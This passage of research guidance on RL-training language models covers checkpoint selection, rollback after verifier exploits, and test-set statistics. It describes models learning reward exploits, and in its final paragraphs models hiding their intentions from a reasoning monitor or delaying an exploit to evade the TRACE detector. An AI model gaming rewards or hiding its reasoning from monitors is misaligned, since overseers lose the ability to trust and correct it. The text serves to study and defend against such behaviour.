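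**A failed audit calls for quicker action than a flat reward.** In Verma's runs, the plotted scores trailed the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so ten flat steps were weak evidence that learning had stalled. Waiting is riskier when an audit has confirmed a growing exploit, because further training reinforces it.

**A good time to stop training is when held-out accuracy has levelled off.** Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, and its accuracy rose from 81.7% to 94.6% in 100 steps. Another 150 steps raised it only to 94.9%, a gain of three questions out of 1,319, and gave the model more time to learn a shortcut.

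**After an exploit appears, it is best to resume training from the last checkpoint with a clean audit, once the verifier has been repaired.** Rolling back only to the point where the reward jumps is often not enough, because an exploit has to become fairly common before it moves the average. Even a checkpoint with a clean audit of 99 outputs may use the exploit up to 3% of the time, and training can reinforce it again if the verifier still accepts it.

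**Comparing clean checkpoints requires a large enough test.** Near 50% accuracy, a test of 36 questions has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and one of 500 has a margin of 4.4 points. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on a set of about 36 trivia questions and only 55.6% on 500. The highest of several scores also tends to be too high. If ten equally good checkpoints each answered a different set of 500 questions, the best score would be about 3.4 points too high on average. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs a final test on new questions. When two checkpoints' scores are too close to tell apart, the earlier checkpoint is the safer choice because it has had less time to drift.

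Researchers can consider more than accuracy when choosing a checkpoint. Ogawa and Kawahara chose their rap model's checkpoint partly for its clean format and varied outputs, which they would not have considered if they had ranked checkpoints by reward alone.

Of the monitoring studies cited here, only the digit-replacement experiment reduced exploitation during training, by using audit labels to change the updates. The mathematics audit and TRACE only detected exploitation. A developer can still protect users by discarding the affected checkpoints, but the reward remains as exploitable as before.

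Adding a detector's score to the reward can teach a model to evade the detector. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* cites earlier work in which models learned to hide their intentions once a monitor of their reasoning became part of the reward. The researchers expect, but did not test, that penalising high TRACE scores during training would have the same effect, because a model could learn to delay the exploit until the end of its trace.
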